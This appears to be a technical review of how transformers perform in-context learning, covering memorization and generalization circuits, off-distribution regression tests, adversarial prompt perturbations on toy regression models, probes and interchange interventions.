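Two papers examine whether a network that changes from one predictor to another also changes how it computes. In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) studied a small transformer on a classification task. They found that memorization and generalization happen in largely independent parts of the network, and that the outcome depends on which part learns faster. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for such parts in transformers on a task closer to language.

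In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had 10 states, and the transformer was trained to predict the next state in a sequence from one of the chains. Depending on K and the training time, its predictions matched one of four Bayes predictors, and the researchers traced a different circuit (a subset of the network's components) for each.

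| Predictor | What it takes from the prompt | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing, from single states | How often each state occurs | The first attention layer averages over the prompt |
| Generalizing, from pairs | Which states have followed the current one | An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what came next |
| Memorizing, from single states | State frequencies, to recognize a training chain | The same averaging, after which feed-forward layers retrieve the chain's stored probabilities |
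| Memorizing, from pairs | Pairs of neighboring states, to recognize a training chain | A "task recognition head" averages encoded pairs into one vector, from which a feed-forward layer retrieves the stored probabilities |

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average over many prompts and measuring how much the output changed. They also tested the task recognition head by interchange intervention, which replaces an activation with its value on another input. When they moved the averaged vector from a chain B prompt into a chain A prompt, the network predicted with chain B's probabilities.

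Below about 94 training chains, the network went on to memorize. Above that number, it first learned to generalize from pairs, and would later switch to memorizing if there were no more than an estimated 7,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a race between circuits. When they slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. They attribute the upper threshold to a limit on how many chains the network can store and retrieve.

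Although a change of predictor came with a change of mechanism in these networks, different mechanisms can also produce the same predictor. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that has a task recognition head and can't form an induction head. When trained on enough chains, it came close to the predictor that generalizes from pairs, as long as its averaged vector had at least about 100 numbers, enough to represent every transition probability. They then restricted the second attention layer of a full transformer to plain averaging, which also rules out an induction head. With vectors of about this size, the transformer still went through all four phases. Matching this predictor therefore doesn't show that a network uses an induction head.

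### When knowing the predictor is enough

The obvious objection to describing a network by its predictor is that a predictor doesn't specify the procedure that computes it. For example, the best single layer of linear attention takes just one preconditioned gradient descent step. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* that such a layer, trained on only a few tasks, can still come close to the error of optimally tuned ridge regression. This doesn't hold for every kind of prompt, since the best single layer can leave a third of the error on noiseless ones. Where it does hold, the network makes near-optimal predictions without solving the ridge problem.

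A defender can reply that knowing the predictor is enough to forecast behavior. Someone who knows the ridge penalty can forecast a large network's answer to an ordinary noisy prompt without knowing whether the network uses gradient descent or Newton's method. The same description may also hold for many networks, even if their internal steps differ. Wurgaft and colleagues forecast how networks behave under new training conditions without looking at their weights.

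The reply fails on prompts that were rare or absent in training. If some kind of prompt makes up a millionth of the training data, an extra squared error of 1 on those prompts raises the average loss by only a millionth, so training does little to reduce that error. Inputs three times the usual size are far rarer than that. In 20 dimensions, a standard Gaussian produces an input that long about once in 10²⁷ draws, and Garg and colleagues' network saw roughly a billion inputs in training. OLS predicts that network's answers very well on ordinary prompts but poorly when the inputs are tripled. The same problem arises if all training inputs lie in a subspace and a test input lies outside it. In such cases, knowing which procedure the network runs can help predict its answers, even though knowing which predictor it approximates does not. For example, a network that takes GD steps of a fixed size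 should overshoot on large inputs.

Forecasts can also fail on prompts that look ordinary but have hidden weights that did not appear in training. A network trained on 2¹⁰ tasks may closely match both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor on those tasks, so either predictor forecasts it well there. Midway between two training tasks, the predictors disagree, and the network's error lies between theirs. The mixing formula might forecast the network correctly, but Wurgaft and colleagues have not yet extended it to new tasks.

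## The case that the network has learned heuristics, and what off-distribution tests show

Many functions besides a textbook solver predict well on a network's training prompts. The network may instead have learned heuristics, meaning rules that work because of particular features of the training data. It would then resemble OLS or gradient descent (GD) on familiar prompts but make errors on others. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the failures of trained transformers on unfamiliar prompts as "consistent with memorization in place of algorithm execution".

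Transformers do learn heuristics on some regression tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on 10-dimensional tasks whose hidden weight vectors had length 1 and lay within a fixed angle of one direction, v. With an angle of 45°, a network early in training did about as well as a second network that was given only each input's component along v. The first network was apparently ignoring the other nine dimensions, though it learned to use them later in training. A narrower angle makes such shortcuts more accurate. If every hidden weight vector lies within 15° of v, predicting v·x without using the examples leaves at most 7% of the labels' variance unexplained.

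### When an off-distribution test is informative

A test can separate two hypotheses only if they predict different outputs for the test inputs. For example, multiplying every label by 3 multiplies the predictions of both OLS and GD by 3, so it can't tell them apart, but tripling the inputs can. Hagiwara notes that his small networks still need such tests, with queries outside the training distribution.

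The hypotheses also differ in how specific their predictions are. OLS has no adjustable constants, so it predicts a definite output for every prompt. GD has a step size and preconditioned GD has a matrix, both set by training. A fair test therefore compares the network with GD using the values that training would have produced, as von Oswald and colleagues did when they rescaled the inputs of a linear layer. In its general form, the heuristics view predicts only that the network will fail somewhere outside its training data. Many learned optimizers would too, so a failure alone is weak evidence for heuristics over a learned optimizer.

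### Training on half of the space

In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested transformers on directions that never occurred in training. They kept Garg and colleagues' 12-layer architecture and task, with 40 examples in 20 dimensions, but projected every training input onto one random 10-dimensional subspace, A. The hidden weights still came from the whole space. They then tested the network on inputs from A, from the 10-dimensional subspace B perpendicular to A, and from the whole space.

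OLS works equally well in A and B. In either subspace it needs only 10 examples, instead of the usual 20, to find the part of the weights that matters, and its error is then zero apart from rounding. The network predicted well in A, but its error was much higher in B, and it also failed on the whole space. When Hill and colleagues blended the two parts of each input, using t times the part in A plus 1 − t times the part in B, the error rose gradually as t fell from 1 to 0. Training for up to three times as long made no appreciable difference.

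Even in A, the network and OLS had similar errors only on short prompts. Once the examples determined the answer, OLS had an error several orders of magnitude lower. This rules out the network running exact OLS, even on familiar prompts. It is weaker evidence against approximate solvers, since any method that stops before reaching the solution leaves some error. The ridge regression baseline also had an error orders of magnitude higher than that of OLS.

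The researchers did consider one solver adapted to the training data, which projects every input onto A and then runs OLS with the original labels. On blended inputs the network's errors differed from this solver's, so the network was not simply running OLS on the familiar part of each input. Their GD baseline matched the claims about transformers less closely. It started from random weights, whereas the proposed constructions start from zero, and it had no learned preconditioning matrix.

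Confining the hidden weights to A, with inputs from the whole space, gave nearly the same results, as did using subspaces of 5 and 15 dimensions. But a failure means something different here, because when the weights lie in A, the part of an input in B never affects its label, and the best possible predictor ignores that part. It then needs only 10 examples where OLS needs 20, and the networks' errors did level off once the number of examples reached the dimension of the training subspace. Such a predictor must fail when the test weights lie in B. When a weight vector was fitted to one network's predictions, its component in A was, on average, about nine times as long as its component in B. The failure therefore shows that the network learned where the weights lie, which a perfect Bayesian learner would also do.

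When only the inputs are confined, the Bayes predictor for the hidden weights is still OLS for inputs in any direction. The network fails in B because its errors on those prompts never counted toward the training loss.

### A spectral signature of failure

Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of failure inside the network. For each prompt, they stacked the activation vectors at the input positions just before the final readout into a matrix and computed its singular vectors, the directions in which the activations are largest. On prompts like those in training, the first two singular vectors were almost the same for every prompt and accounted for most of the activations' size. On prompts with inputs in B, the leading directions changed from prompt to prompt, and the activations spread over more directions.

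The researchers called the two stable directions a spectral signature and used them to detect unfamiliar prompts. They measured how closely each prompt's first two directions matched the usual ones and marked the region that should contain 95% of familiar prompts.

| Network's training inputs | New prompts in A inside the region | New prompts in B inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| In A only | 94% | 19% |
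| In the whole space | 91% | 93% |

Prompts that matched the signature also had lower errors. The researchers calculated this correlation on prompts from A and B together, so the difference between the two groups could produce much of it.

The signature may help warn that a network's predictions are unreliable, but it provides little evidence about which algorithm the network runs. The readout always takes the prediction from the same direction in the activations, so any accurate network must vary its final activations along that direction, whether it computes the prediction by least squares, gradient descent or a heuristic.

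### A gradient step that fails the same test

Failure in B shows that the network doesn't compute OLS on all inputs, but the network could still be running a learned optimizer whose constants suit only the training directions. Hill and colleagues don't work through such a case, but it is easy to derive one for a single layer of linear attention.

Suppose the inputs have two dimensions. With the starting weights that Zhang and colleagues used, the layer's prediction for a query x always has the form

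ŷ = u gᵀKx, with g = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

as Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, explain. Here u is a single number and K is a 2-by-2 matrix. Training reduces the average of ½(ŷ − y)², where y is the query's true label. The gradient of this loss with respect to K is the average of

(ŷ − y) u g xᵀ.

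Now let every training input lie along the first axis. Both g and x then have a zero in their second entry, so the matrix gxᵀ is zero everywhere except in the top left corner. Training changes only that entry of K, and the other three keep their starting values. If the weights start small and positive, u grows to about 1, and uK ends up close to

c · diag(1, 0),

where diag(1, 0) is the matrix with 1 and 0 on its diagonal. For Gaussian inputs with variance 1, the best c is n/(n + 2). The layer therefore computes

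ŵ = β diag(1, 0) Xᵀy, with β = 1/(n + 2),

which is one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero. With 40 examples, it removes about 95% of the squared error on the training distribution.

When this layer gets two examples along the second axis, (0, 1) with label 3 and (0, 2) with label 6, it predicts 0 for the query (0, 1), while OLS predicts 3. The layer predicts 0 because diag(1, 0) turns the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ = (0, 15) into (0, 0). If the same examples and query were along the first axis, the sum would be (15, 0). With β = 1/4, the value for a layer trained on two examples, the layer would then predict 3.75.

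The layer also reproduces the gradual failure on blended inputs. For long prompts and hidden weights with variance 1, its squared error is t²(1 − t²)² + (1 − t)², compared with (1 − t)² for OLS on the projected inputs.

| Share t of the familiar part | Error of the gradient step | Error of OLS on projected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
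| 0 | 1 | 1 |

So a layer can do well on the training subspace, fail on the perpendicular one, get gradually worse in between and differ from projected OLS, even though it takes a gradient step on every prompt. This doesn't show that the 12-layer networks do the same. Their activations on inputs in B were large and unstable, which suggests that they respond erratically to those inputs instead of ignoring them.

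A network that looks up labels can fail in the same way. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analyze one layer of softmax attention on prompts where each input is one of K perpendicular unit vectors. To predict well, the layer only has to find examples with the same input as the query and return their label. If the test vectors are perpendicular to all the training vectors, attention spreads evenly over the examples, and the layer predicts the average label. With 10 vectors, this leaves 90% of the labels' variance unexplained. One of these layers takes a gradient step and the other looks up a label, so we can't tell from failure on perpendicular inputs which kind of procedure a network runs.

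### Shifts that transformers handle

Transformers generalize beyond their training tasks in some studies, but those studies used different shifts. Goddard and colleagues trained networks on tasks whose weights lay within a certain angle of v, and varied that angle. They then tested weights in every direction, including almost opposite to v. When the angle was below about 120°, the networks did well only on tasks like those in training. When it was larger, the error was low and nearly the same in all directions. With noisy labels, the threshold was about 135°. Using 2 or 3 layers instead of 10 did not change the threshold.

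This is evidence against the view that a network only fits its training distribution. The Bayes predictor for these training tasks always returns a weight vector within the training angle, so it fails on tasks outside that angle. Above the threshold, the networks did better on those tasks than this predictor and about as well as OLS, although their error didn't fall to zero. The result is less surprising in 10 dimensions, where 94% of all directions lie within 120° of v, but the threshold was about the same in 3 dimensions, where only 75% do.

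Goddard and colleagues suggest that Hill and colleagues' tasks are harder because the test weights are perpendicular to every training weight vector. By contrast, when a network is trained on tasks within 120° of v, a task 175° from v is only 55° from the nearest training tasks. That network's training weight vectors also vary in all 10 dimensions.

For linear attention, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that if the training weights come from several subspaces, the best single layer also works for weights elsewhere in their span (all combinations of vectors from those subspaces), even in regions that never occur in training. This is because a linear layer's average loss depends on the hidden weights only through their variances and correlations. Training on the two axes of a plane therefore gives the same layer as training on the whole plane, as long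 as these statistics match. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) found something similar for a GPT-2 model and nonlinear functions. After training on multiples of three basic functions, one function at a time, the model also predicted well on mixtures of them.

Training data that covers the span is not always enough for a network to generalize. Weights within 15° of v span all 10 dimensions, yet the networks trained on them failed on weights outside that range. Deng and colleagues describe another exception, in which their softmax layer does no better than guessing when the query points along the average of the training vectors, even if the test vectors span the same space as the training vectors.

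Some results look like robustness to distribution shift even though the networks were tested on the distribution they were trained on. Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, found that transformers matched or beat OLS and ridge regression on many non-Gaussian problems. But in their experiments with unusual inputs, they trained and tested each network on the same distribution. The transformers also beat OLS when the hidden weights came from an exponential distribution. Such weights are always positive, which a network can learn during training but OLS doesn't take into account.

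| Study | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Inputs in all 20 dimensions | Inputs in a 10-dimensional subspace | Error almost unchanged |
| Hill and colleagues | Inputs or weights in a 10-dimensional subspace | Inputs or weights in the perpendicular subspace | Failure |
| Goddard and colleagues | Weights within 120° of v or more | Weights in all directions | Success |
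| *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* | Weights in several subspaces | Weights elsewhere in their span | Success for the best linear layer |
| Cao and colleagues | Non-Gaussian inputs | Inputs from the same distribution | Success, without a shift from training |

Broader training data can also fix a failure. When Hill and colleagues multiplied the inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10, networks trained at a single scale made rapidly growing errors. A network trained on inputs at one, two and three times the usual scale did much better on unfamiliar scales. The error on rescaled inputs therefore depends partly on the training data and is not a fixed limit of the architecture.

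### Precision and larger labels

Researchers can also measure how precisely a network solves ordinary problems. If they run long enough, OLS and gradient descent reach the limits of computer arithmetic, a squared error of about 10⁻¹⁴ for the usual 32-bit numbers. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the error of transformers stopped falling at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude above that of gradient descent.

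Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, later got much lower errors, so the earlier plateau was not a fixed limit. They trained transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with 20 examples in 5 dimensions, and the deepest reached an error of about 10⁻⁸. But going from 32 to 64 layers hardly helped. If 32 layers of GD steps reduce the error to 10⁻⁸, another 32 should reduce it to about 10⁻¹⁶, or to the limit of numerical precision. Liu and colleagues concluded that transformers do not learn standard numerical algorithms.

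A network running gradient descent with imprecise arithmetic would also stop improving. If each step removes 10% of the remaining error in the weights but adds a new error of up to 10⁻⁵, the total error can stay as high as 10⁻⁴ no matter how many steps follow. This corresponds to a squared error of about 10⁻⁸.

There is good evidence that transformers have trouble multiplying precisely. Liu and colleagues trained them on single operations and found that two layers could copy numbers or apply a linear map with a squared error of 10⁻⁸, but even eight layers reached only 10⁻⁶ when multiplying pairs of numbers. They also proved that one softmax attention layer with a single head can't square its inputs exactly. The plateau therefore rules out precise gradient descent, but the network could still be running either a rough version of gradient descent or a heuristic.

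Their test with larger labels is harder to explain this way. When they made the hidden weights, and therefore the labels, 10 times as large, the squared error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of 10⁸. OLS, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, Newton's method and GD from zero all multiply the labels by a matrix that depends only on the inputs. Labels 10 times as large therefore give predictions 10 times as large, and the squared error rises only by a factor of 100, whatever the step sizes or preconditioning matrix. So the network did not run any of these procedures on the larger labels, even approximately, though it might still approximate one of them over the usual range.

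In another experiment, the researchers knew the intended computation because they had trained three-layer models without softmax to output the gradient for a given weight vector. They then applied each model repeatedly to solve the whole problem. One model used linear attention, and the other used gated convolutions, which combine a weighted sum over positions with multiplication. Both learned the gradient with an average squared error of about 10⁻¹³ and solved problems like those in training with an error of about 10⁻¹².

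The convolutional and linear attention models both matched gradient descent almost perfectly on the training distribution. On larger labels, the convolutional model generalized far better than the ordinary transformer, but the linear attention model did almost as badly as the transformer, and its estimates eventually diverged. A network can therefore carry out accurate gradient descent steps on familiar problems and still fail on larger labels.

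### Adversarial transfer

Anwar and colleagues searched for unusual prompts instead of choosing a shift in advance. In their hijacking attacks, they changed a few examples in a prompt so that a model would predict a chosen wrong value for the query, then gave the same altered prompt to another model. If two models compute the same function, an attack on one must also work on the other.

If a model makes its prediction with a single GD step, an attacker can choose the output by changing one example. Suppose the prediction β Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x) is 4 and the attacker wants 10. If β(x₁·x) is 0.5, raising the first label by 12 adds the missing 6. Attacks calculated with such a formula worked on trained linear layers. On GPT-2-style networks, they increased the error but did not produce the chosen value. That failure only confirms that these networks don't take just one GD step.

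The comparison with OLS is more informative. The further the target was from the true answer, the more the predictions of OLS and the transformers differed on altered prompts. Attacks that changed inputs transferred better from OLS to transformers than from transformers to OLS. Even a network that computes OLS on nearly every prompt would probably show this asymmetry, because a search for ways to mislead the network tends to find the prompts where it departs from OLS. The searches may also have moved the inputs by different amounts, since the one against OLS took 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and the one against transformers took 100 steps with a learning rate of 1.

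Attacks also transferred between transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and training prompts. They transferred well between networks with 3 or 6 layers, but less well the deeper the networks were. Anwar and colleagues suggest that large networks may learn different algorithms even when trained the same way.

They also acknowledge that the networks might run one algorithm with different constants. In the example above, a second layer with half the step size would predict 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the altered one, so the attack would miss its target of 10 even though both layers take one GD step. Poor transfer shows that two networks compute different functions on unusual prompts, but not that they use different algorithms.

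Transformers became much harder to hijack after the researchers added altered prompts to their training data. When the alterations were to the inputs, this training reduced accuracy on ordinary prompts only a little. OLS stays easy to hijack because its predictions are linear in the labels. So two transformers can be about equally accurate on ordinary prompts but behave very differently on altered ones, depending on what else was in their training data.

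### What a decisive test needs

For a decisive test, researchers need to specify the rival procedures in advance, including the constants that training would give them, and choose inputs on which their outputs differ. Suppose all training inputs lie in subspace A and the test inputs lie in the perpendicular subspace B. The table shows what several procedures would do.

| Procedure after training in A | Prediction in B | Prediction when all labels are 10 times as large |
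|---|---|---|
| OLS | Correct after enough examples | 10 times as large |
| GD with one learned step size | Close to correct after enough steps | 10 times as large |
| GD with a learned matrix that is zero outside A | Zero | 10 times as large |
| Softmax lookup by similarity of inputs | Average of the labels | 10 times as large |
| A heuristic that depends on the usual size of the labels | Depends on the heuristic | Usually not 10 times as large |

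Testing only whether the network fails in B would group the third and fourth procedures with every heuristic. Comparing the network's predictions with zero and with the average label would separate them. Enlarging the labels tests the first four procedures at once, without requiring knowledge of their constants, but can't separate those four from each other. Small changes in label size would be most useful, because a network may approximate one of these procedures only over a limited range.

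If the network matches none of the listed procedures, it may be using a heuristic, or a solver that nobody included. To support the heuristic explanation directly, researchers would have to write the heuristic down and use it to predict the network's errors on new prompts. The rule "predict v·x" can be tested this way because it gives a definite wrong answer for every task whose weights point away from v.

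## What probes and causal interventions add

Gradient descent (GD) and Newton's method with the matching start give the same output on every prompt, so no test input can separate them. To tell such procedures apart, researchers have to examine the network's internal activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes methods that only observe a network from methods that change part of it to find causes. Probes only observe activations, while in a causal intervention researchers change an activation and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

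### Reading quantities out of the activations

Akyürek and colleagues probed a transformer trained on 4-dimensional regression for two quantities, the vector Xᵀy and the OLS weights. They froze the network and trained a separate probe for each quantity, layer and number of examples. Each probe takes a learned weighted average of the activations across prompt positions, then applies a linear map or a small neural network.

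Xᵀy became readable around layer 7 and the OLS weights around layer 12. The probes could read neither accurately from the input layer. The neural-network probes did better than the linear ones, so the transformer seems to store both quantities nonlinearly, unlike the networks in the paper's proofs.

A flexible probe might compute a quantity that the transformer never computed. The control for this was another transformer, trained on prompts whose hidden weights were always (1, 1, 1, 1), so it could predict by adding up the query's coordinates and ignoring the examples. When this network was given prompts with varied hidden weights, probes recovered Xᵀy from it much less accurately than from the main network. So the probes can't compute Xᵀy from every transformer's activations. But the control network didn't need to retain any information about the examples, and the main network might encode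 something closely related to Xᵀy instead of Xᵀy itself.

The hidden weights and Xᵀy are correlated, so a probe could predict one fairly well by reading the other, especially on long prompts. With standard Gaussian inputs and no noise, the weights explain a share n/(n + d + 1) of the variance in Xᵀy, where n is the number of examples and d the dimension. In 4 dimensions, that is 44% with 4 examples and 89% with 40. But probes could recover Xᵀy about five layers before the weights, which suggests that the early probes were not simply reading the finished weights.

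Even if the network computes Xᵀy, we learn little about which solver it uses. OLS, ridge regression and Newton's method each multiply Xᵀy by a matrix. Gradient descent from zero takes βXᵀy as its first estimate and uses Xᵀy again in every later step. All of these methods need Xᵀy before they have the final weights, so they all fit the order that the probes found. The result is better evidence against the idea that the network looks up the labels of similar inputs, since that would need neither Xᵀy nor the weights.

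Researchers could instead probe for quantities that only one solver produces. In the earlier two-example prompt, GD reaches the weights (2.0, 1.125) after its third step, and Newton's method never produces them. But these weights can be computed from the examples, so a flexible probe might recover them from a network that never uses them.

### Why a readable quantity may be unused

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 small transformers to predict the motion of a mass on a spring from its earlier positions and velocities. A matrix A describes how the spring acts on the mass, and Δt is the time between observations. They considered three methods the networks might use, each needing a different matrix.

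| Method | How it predicts the next point | Matrix it needs | Variance explained by the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Combines several earlier points and their rates of change | AΔt | 66% |
| Taylor expansion | Adds up corrections from higher and higher powers of AΔt | (AΔt)³, among others | 67% |
| Matrix exponential | Multiplies the latest point by one matrix, which is exact | e^(AΔt) | 84% |

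Probes could read all three matrices fairly well, although a network needs only one method. The researchers then built artificial activations from e^(AΔt) alone. Probes for the other two matrices did about as well on these activations as on real ones, so those matrices may be readable only because they are closely related to one the network uses.

An intervention gave clearer evidence. The researchers predicted each network's activations from one of the three matrices and replaced the real activations with the predicted ones. With e^(AΔt), 18 of the 25 networks still did better than guessing, compared with 11 for each of the other matrices, and the best errors were about ten times lower. The analysis worked much less well for springs with friction. Even without friction, it identifies only the matrix that the network applies to the latest point. It doesn't show how the network first works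 out that matrix from the earlier points.

A network can also solve a problem without containing the quantity that researchers look for. Kantamneni and colleagues point out two ways to predict from a single example when x is a single number. Suppose the example is x = 2 with label 6, and the query is 4. A network can divide 6 by 2 to get the hidden weight, 3, and multiply it by 4. Or it can divide 4 by 2 and multiply the label by the result. Both give 12, but a probe for the hidden weight should succeed only on a network that computes it. A failed probe is therefore not evidence that a network relies on heuristics.

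### How an interchange intervention works

*PatchLens* (2026) describes an interchange intervention as three runs of the network. In the first two, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, researchers repeat the Colosseum prompt but replace the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activation was enough to change it.

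Other causal interventions replace the activation with its average over many prompts, with zeros, or with its value on a noisy input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also describes interchange interventions that swap only the part of an activation along a chosen direction. Swapping only part of the activation is often necessary in regression, because the vector at one position may hold an input, a label and several intermediate results at once.

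To test an algorithm by swapping activations between two prompts, researchers have to specify which activation stands for which variable in the algorithm, not just find an activation that affects the output. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and compare its answer with the network's. The test is strongest when the expected answer differs from the network's usual answer to either prompt.

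### What each solver predicts after a swap

Prompt A is the earlier example, with input (1, 0) labeled 2 and input (1, 1) labeled 3. Its OLS weights are (2, 1), S has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Xᵀy is (5, 3). Prompt B has input (1, 1) labeled 4 and input (1, −1) labeled −2. Its OLS weights are (1, 3), S is 2I, and the inverse of S is 0.5I. Suppose researchers run the network on B, then copy one intermediate result from that run into its run on A.

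If the network runs GD, researchers would naturally copy the current weight vector. The remaining steps use A's examples, so they move the weights from (1, 3) back toward (2, 1). If the network runs Newton's method, researchers would copy the approximate inverse, and the remaining iterations would bring it closer to the inverse of A's matrix S. A closed-form solver computes the inverse once, multiplies it by Xᵀy and never corrects it.

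| Procedure | Copied from B | Final weights, no steps left | One step left | Three steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD with β = 0.5 | Weights (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 2.5) | (1.375, 2) |
| Newton's method | Approximate inverse 0.5I | (2.5, 1.5) | (1.75, 1) | (1.98, 1.03) |
| Closed form | Inverse 0.5I | (2.5, 1.5) | No further steps | No further steps |

The weights (2.5, 1.5) are correct for neither prompt. They combine B's inverse with A's Xᵀy, so producing them would be strong evidence that the network multiplies these two quantities. The speed of the network's recovery also helps distinguish GD from Newton's method. After ten steps GD would still be at about (1.86, 1.23), while Newton's method reaches about (1.94, 1.06) in two iterations.

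Some swaps would make Newton's method fail completely. Suppose B's inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, so that the inverse is I. This inverse is too large for A, and Newton's method increases the error because each iteration squares I − SM. The weights become (−3, −2) after one iteration and (−11, −7) after two. After a swap of weights, GD recovers from any starting point as long as its step size suits A.

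Researchers can also choose prompts for which a swap should have no effect. If A and B have the same inputs and differ only in their labels, S is the same for both, and so is every approximate inverse. Copying a state that encodes the inverse from one prompt to the other should then change nothing, whereas copying one that encodes the weights should change the prediction. If the prompts have the same hidden weights but different inputs, the OLS weights are the same and the inverses differ. Together, these two experiments would show whether a state encodes weights or an inverse, even if researchers don't know the step size.

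When swapping a value inside the network leaves the output unchanged, *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information was elsewhere. For an iterative solver this may be wrong, because later layers may have corrected the swapped value. To check, researchers would need to repeat the swap at several layers and see whether its effect grows toward the end of the network.

The state may also be spread over the whole prompt in a form that researchers can't copy directly from one run to another. In the network that Fu and colleagues constructed for Newton's method, each example's position stores the product Mx. To give prompt A the matrix from prompt B, researchers have to multiply that matrix by A's inputs, which produces activations that occur in neither run. GD on residuals presents the same problem, because position j stores yⱼ − w·xⱼ. In such cases, researchers must understand the encoding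 well enough to write a new state into the network.

### Interventions on regression networks

Few researchers have intervened on transformers trained for regression. The published experiments test where a network stores information about the task, and don't try to distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method or a closed-form solution.

Another experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues is the closest to the swaps above. They trained 25 transformers, with one to five layers, on regression with a single input number and no noise. For each network, they fitted a formula that predicts the activations from the hidden weight w and w², then replaced the activations with the formula's values for w = 0.5. In 4 networks, the predictions changed to match a weight of 0.5. The intervention partly worked in 5 others and failed in 16. Some networks represented w² and, after the intervention, behaved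 as if w were either 0.5 or −0.5.

The four successes are good evidence that those networks compute an explicit weight and multiply the query by it. They don't show how the networks compute the weight, since gradient descent, Newton's method and simple division all produce one. The failures are harder to interpret, because those networks might use a method without an explicit weight or store the weight in a form the formula didn't capture.

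Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, moved an activation between prompts without first working out how the network encodes the regression weights. They trained a three-layer transformer on 6-dimensional regression, with a placeholder at the start of every prompt. They then copied the activation at a label's position in a prompt full of examples to the placeholder in a prompt that contained only a query. The squared error was about 0.25, roughly 20% of the error from guessing (about 1.2). The regression weights used in training came from six clusters, and a vector that identified only the right cluster would have left at least 60% of the error. The copied vector must therefore have contained much more information about the weights.

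This result counts against the pure residual form of GD in that network. In that form, the layers need the examples' inputs to predict a new query's label, and the query-only prompt has no examples. The result doesn't show how the network computed the vector. Yang and colleagues also found that the information was less distinct in deeper networks, where it seemed to spread across layers. When they put an extra symbol between each input and its label, they found no such vector.

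In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interpret such a vector differently. They analyzed linear attention on regression prompts in which each label is a vector and a blank position separates each input from its label. In the solutions they derived, the first layer fills the blank positions with weighted sums of the examples. A copied activation then acts like a single combined example, and later layers apply a form of gradient descent to it. The weights of their trained networks closely matched this structure.

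If the weights in the sum are fixed in advance, the combined-example account predicts a much larger error than Yang and colleagues measured. The combined input then points in a direction unrelated to the hidden weights, so in six dimensions one such example reveals one direction out of six and leaves about five sixths of the error, compared with the measured 20%. A softmax network could do better by letting the labels affect the sum. For instance, it could use Xᵀy as the combined input, which on long prompts points almost along the hidden weights. "Combined example" and "estimate of the weights" would then describe nearly the same vector.

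Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, trained 12-layer transformers on labels that depend linearly on Φ(x), where Φ is a fixed neural network that transforms the inputs. An efficient solution computes Φ(x) first and then does linear regression on the results. The probe results fit this solution, since the lower layers came to encode Φ(x) and the ridge regression prediction became steadily more readable in later layers.

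To check whether the upper layers do regression on their own, researchers cut one trained network at layer 4 and gave its upper part plain linear regression problems, without Φ. The upper part had never received raw inputs, so they trained one new transformer layer to convert the inputs into a form it could use. The combination came close to the best possible error. A single transformer layer trained alone on these prompts did no better than guessing, so the upper layers must have done most of the regression. This is strong evidence that the network contains a reusable regression module, but it doesn't show whether that module runs GD, Newton's method or something else.

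Other interventions test whether a network keeps separate mechanisms for remembered and new tasks. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained a 16-layer transformer on 6-dimensional regression with three possible weight vectors. They computed a vector for each task by averaging its activations and subtracting the overall average, then replaced the matching part of the network's activations with random mixtures of the three vectors. The typical distance between the network's output and the prediction for the chosen mixture fell from 2.8 to 1.1. Labels in this kind of task are typically about 2.5 in size, so the match is rough, but the output clearly responds to the mixture. We would expect this if the network averages over remembered tasks, as the memorizing Bayes predictor does.

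They also trained networks on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the prompts, and many rare tasks. They removed different parts of the activations in layers 9 to 12 and measured how much of the benefit from the examples was lost.

| Part of the activations removed | Benefit lost on common tasks | Benefit lost on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Space spanned by the common tasks' vectors | 83.6% | −1.0% |
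| Directions chosen for their effect on other tasks | 3.0% | 85.4% |

Removing random directions reduced performance by only about 2%. These results suggest that memorizing and generalizing can depend on different activations in regression too. However, Yan and colleagues subtracted more than the full component along the chosen directions, which reverses the component instead of erasing it and may push the activations outside their usual range. They also say that the directions used for new tasks don't explain how the network generalizes.

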